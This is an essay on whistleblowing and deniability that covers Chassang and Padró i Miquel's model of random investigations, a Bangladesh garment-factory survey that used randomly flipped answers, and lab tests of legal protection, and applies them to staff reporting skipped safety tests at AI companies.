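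Chassang and Padró i Miquel think anonymity often fails because too few people know about the misconduct. If a police officer takes a bribe on patrol and an investigation follows, he knows that his partner reported him. Their mathematical model, published in final form as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), shows how the threat of retaliation works and what might weaken it.

The model has three people: a manager who may misbehave, an employee who would see it, and a director who can investigate. The director first decides how often to investigate with and without a complaint. The manager then decides whether to misbehave, and can threaten to punish the employee if an investigation follows. Finally, the employee decides whether to complain. The manager sees whether the director investigates, but not the complaint.

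Suppose the director investigates only after complaints. An investigation then proves that the employee complained. If the manager threatens severe retaliation for complaining, the employee stays silent and no investigation takes place. The manager loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out.

If the director also sometimes investigates when nobody has complained, staying silent no longer guarantees the employee's safety. The manager also has to carry out his threat after a random investigation, or it loses its force. That means punishing someone who did what he wanted, at some loss to himself.

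The ratio between the two rates of investigation is what matters, because a high ratio makes an investigation strong evidence of a complaint. In one numerical example from the 2014 version, the manager gains 5 units from misconduct and loses 10 if the director investigates it. The formulas give an ideal policy of investigating after 50% of complaints, and about 5% of the time when there is no complaint. The 50% rate gives him an expected loss of 5, which cancels his gain. The 5% rate is just high enough that he would lose as much by silencing the employee as he gains.

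The simple version assumes that an investigation does an honest manager no harm and that employees never make malicious accusations. Real companies don't always meet these assumptions. If random investigations also harm honest managers, they have less reason to stay honest, and a rule that protects whistleblowers also protects liars. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest starting with few investigations, but with enough random ones that people dare to complain, then increasing the rates of random and complaint-triggered investigations in proportion. If the number of complaints changes as these rates rise, misconduct must have fallen by at least as much. In their general model, a single complaint rate is compatible with any level of misconduct, from none to universal.

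This idea can work in a small team, where anonymity is weakest. Suppose an AI company's reviewers examine the full test logs of one launch in 20, chosen at random, and of launches that someone has complained about. When the reviewers arrive, a manager with two evaluators can't be sure that either of them said anything. The reviewers would have to behave identically in both kinds of review. If they immediately asked about the missing test of a complete break-in, the manager would know that somebody had told them.

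A manager might also adapt to easier reporting. Sarnoff and Sayed's *Misconduct in Organizations* (2025) uses a different model to show that it can sometimes harm employees, because managers may switch to harmful acts that employees don't want to report. At an AI company, a manager who no longer dared to cancel a whole test might cut an hour from each of 40 tests, and nobody would think any single cut worth reporting.

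### Flipped answers in Bangladesh

Chassang later helped test deniability in a real company. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers were asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

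The researchers asked about half of the workers, chosen at random, directly. For the rest, the survey system changed one in five "no" answers to "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged. Interviewers explained this before asking the questions. A worker who said "yes" could deny it, because any recorded "yes" might have come from the system.

Nobody can tell which individual answers are real, but the overall rate is easy to recover. If *p* is the chance that the system flips a "no", the recorded rate consists of everyone who said "yes" plus a share *p* of everyone who said "no". Rearranging gives:

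true rate = (observed rate − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and the system records 36% of answers as "yes". The true rate is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20%. Out of 100 people, 20 said "yes" and the system flipped 16 of the other 80. ("True" here means what people told the interviewer, which may still be less than what happened.)

In that example, a manager who assumed a leaked "yes" was genuine would have a 56% chance of being right. If only 2% of workers had really said "yes", he would be right about 9% of the time, so the method protects workers most when complaints are rare.

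After correcting for the flipped answers, Boudreau and colleagues found large increases in reporting:

| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The three effects are almost the same in percentage points. The relative increases differ so much mainly because few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly.

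The researchers also tried making friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither clearly increased reporting on its own.

Confusion does not explain the results. About 9% of the workers in the flipping group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when the researchers counted all of those workers as having said "no", increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points remained. It is harder to rule out that workers felt reassured by the interviewers, who also told them that it was safe to report an issue. As a check, everyone answered another sensitive question, about requests for leave, without any flipping. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that the workers understood when their answers were protected. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive, and propose repeating the experiment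 with the same reassuring words but with only one answer in 100 flipped.

The correction also assumes that nobody made false accusations. A worker who wanted a supervisor's job might have a motive to lie, but the effect was not consistently larger among workers with enough schooling to be promoted. However, the company used the answers only as overall statistics, so a lie could not have got a particular supervisor dismissed, and people might behave differently if it could.

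An older method has respondents add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die and answering "yes" whenever it shows a one. Frightened people tend to say "no" whatever the die shows, and once enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Automatic flipping avoids this problem, but employees have to trust whoever runs the system.

### A survey about skipped tests

An AI company could use the same method to ask its technical staff, "In the past six months, did you see anyone record a safety test as complete when it was not?" If 500 people answered and the system recorded 36% as "yes", the company could estimate that about 100 had seen this. Random flipping would add an error of about four percentage points either way, which is small enough for the board to act on the result.

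With ten people, the error would be about 28 points. With two evaluators, the formula can only give −25%, 37.5% or 100%, none of which is useful. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by flipping a fixed two of every ten answers instead of leaving the number to chance, but this weakens the protection. If a manager knows the system flips exactly one answer in a group of five and sees two recorded as "yes", he can tell that at least one is real.

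A survey like this also can't identify which test is missing. If the company adds a box for details, an evaluator who writes "nobody tested a complete break-in" has probably revealed her identity to her manager. And the company can't fairly punish anyone based on a "yes" that a computer may have generated. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to noisy reports, such as training or a more thorough annual review. An AI company could audit the test logs of a department with a high estimated rate.

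Deniability does not help an evaluator who is asking for two more colleagues, because she wants her manager to know who is asking and for what.

In the Bangladeshi factories, victims were also fairly isolated. When at least one surveyed member of a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8%. A channel that acts only after a second complaint would therefore miss most cases there. It would probably also work badly for reports of skipped safety tests, since often only one or two people know that a test did not run.

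### Legal protection in the laboratory

The law can make speaking up less risky without hiding who spoke. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), the economists Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory game about fraud at a company. In one version, employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that their employer had broken the law. This produced more truthful reports but also more false ones, and the false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Both problems were smaller when protection depended on evidence.

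This is a reason to be cautious about very generous laws, but a weaker one for missed safety work than for fraud. An investigator could take just an afternoon to compare a requirement of 30 person-days with a log showing 18, and so could quickly disprove a false report. California's requirement of "reasonable cause to believe" seems a sensible compromise for such cases.

Legal protection may also change less than lawmakers hope. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a finding that US federal employees reported more retaliation in 1992 than in 1980, although Congress had strengthened their protection in between. Employers may have ignored the law, or employees may have become more willing to describe their treatment as retaliation.

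### From factories to AI companies

The garment workers averaged under seven years of schooling, and many could not easily afford to lose their jobs. A senior AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job within weeks. If the garment workers kept quiet because they feared dismissal, deniability might make less difference to the researcher.

On the other hand, she may have more money at stake. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, whereas a student in Amsterdam risked only an awkward conversation. Shares that an employee can't yet sell give her a reason to stay quiet even if she doesn't fear unemployment. They also give her a financial interest in the launch going ahead, which flipping survey answers can't change.

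AI staff would easily understand the formula, but they might trust the system less than the factory workers did, because they know from building software that a company can log the original answer before flipping it. An outside organisation would probably have to run the survey and let employees inspect the code.

The size of the effect in Bangladesh therefore can't be applied to an AI company. Harassment also carries a stigma that an unfinished test doesn't. But the same threat can arise wherever a manager can punish an employee who knows something damaging and an investigation would reveal that she reported it.

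A large AI company could test this cheaply by surveying its own technical staff about skipped tests. It could ask a random half directly and ask the other half with some answers flipped at random. If the corrected rate were much higher in the second group, the company would know that its ordinary surveys were missing some skipped tests. If the two rates were similar, fear of being identified might not be the main obstacle to speaking up, or the staff might not trust the flipping to protect them.
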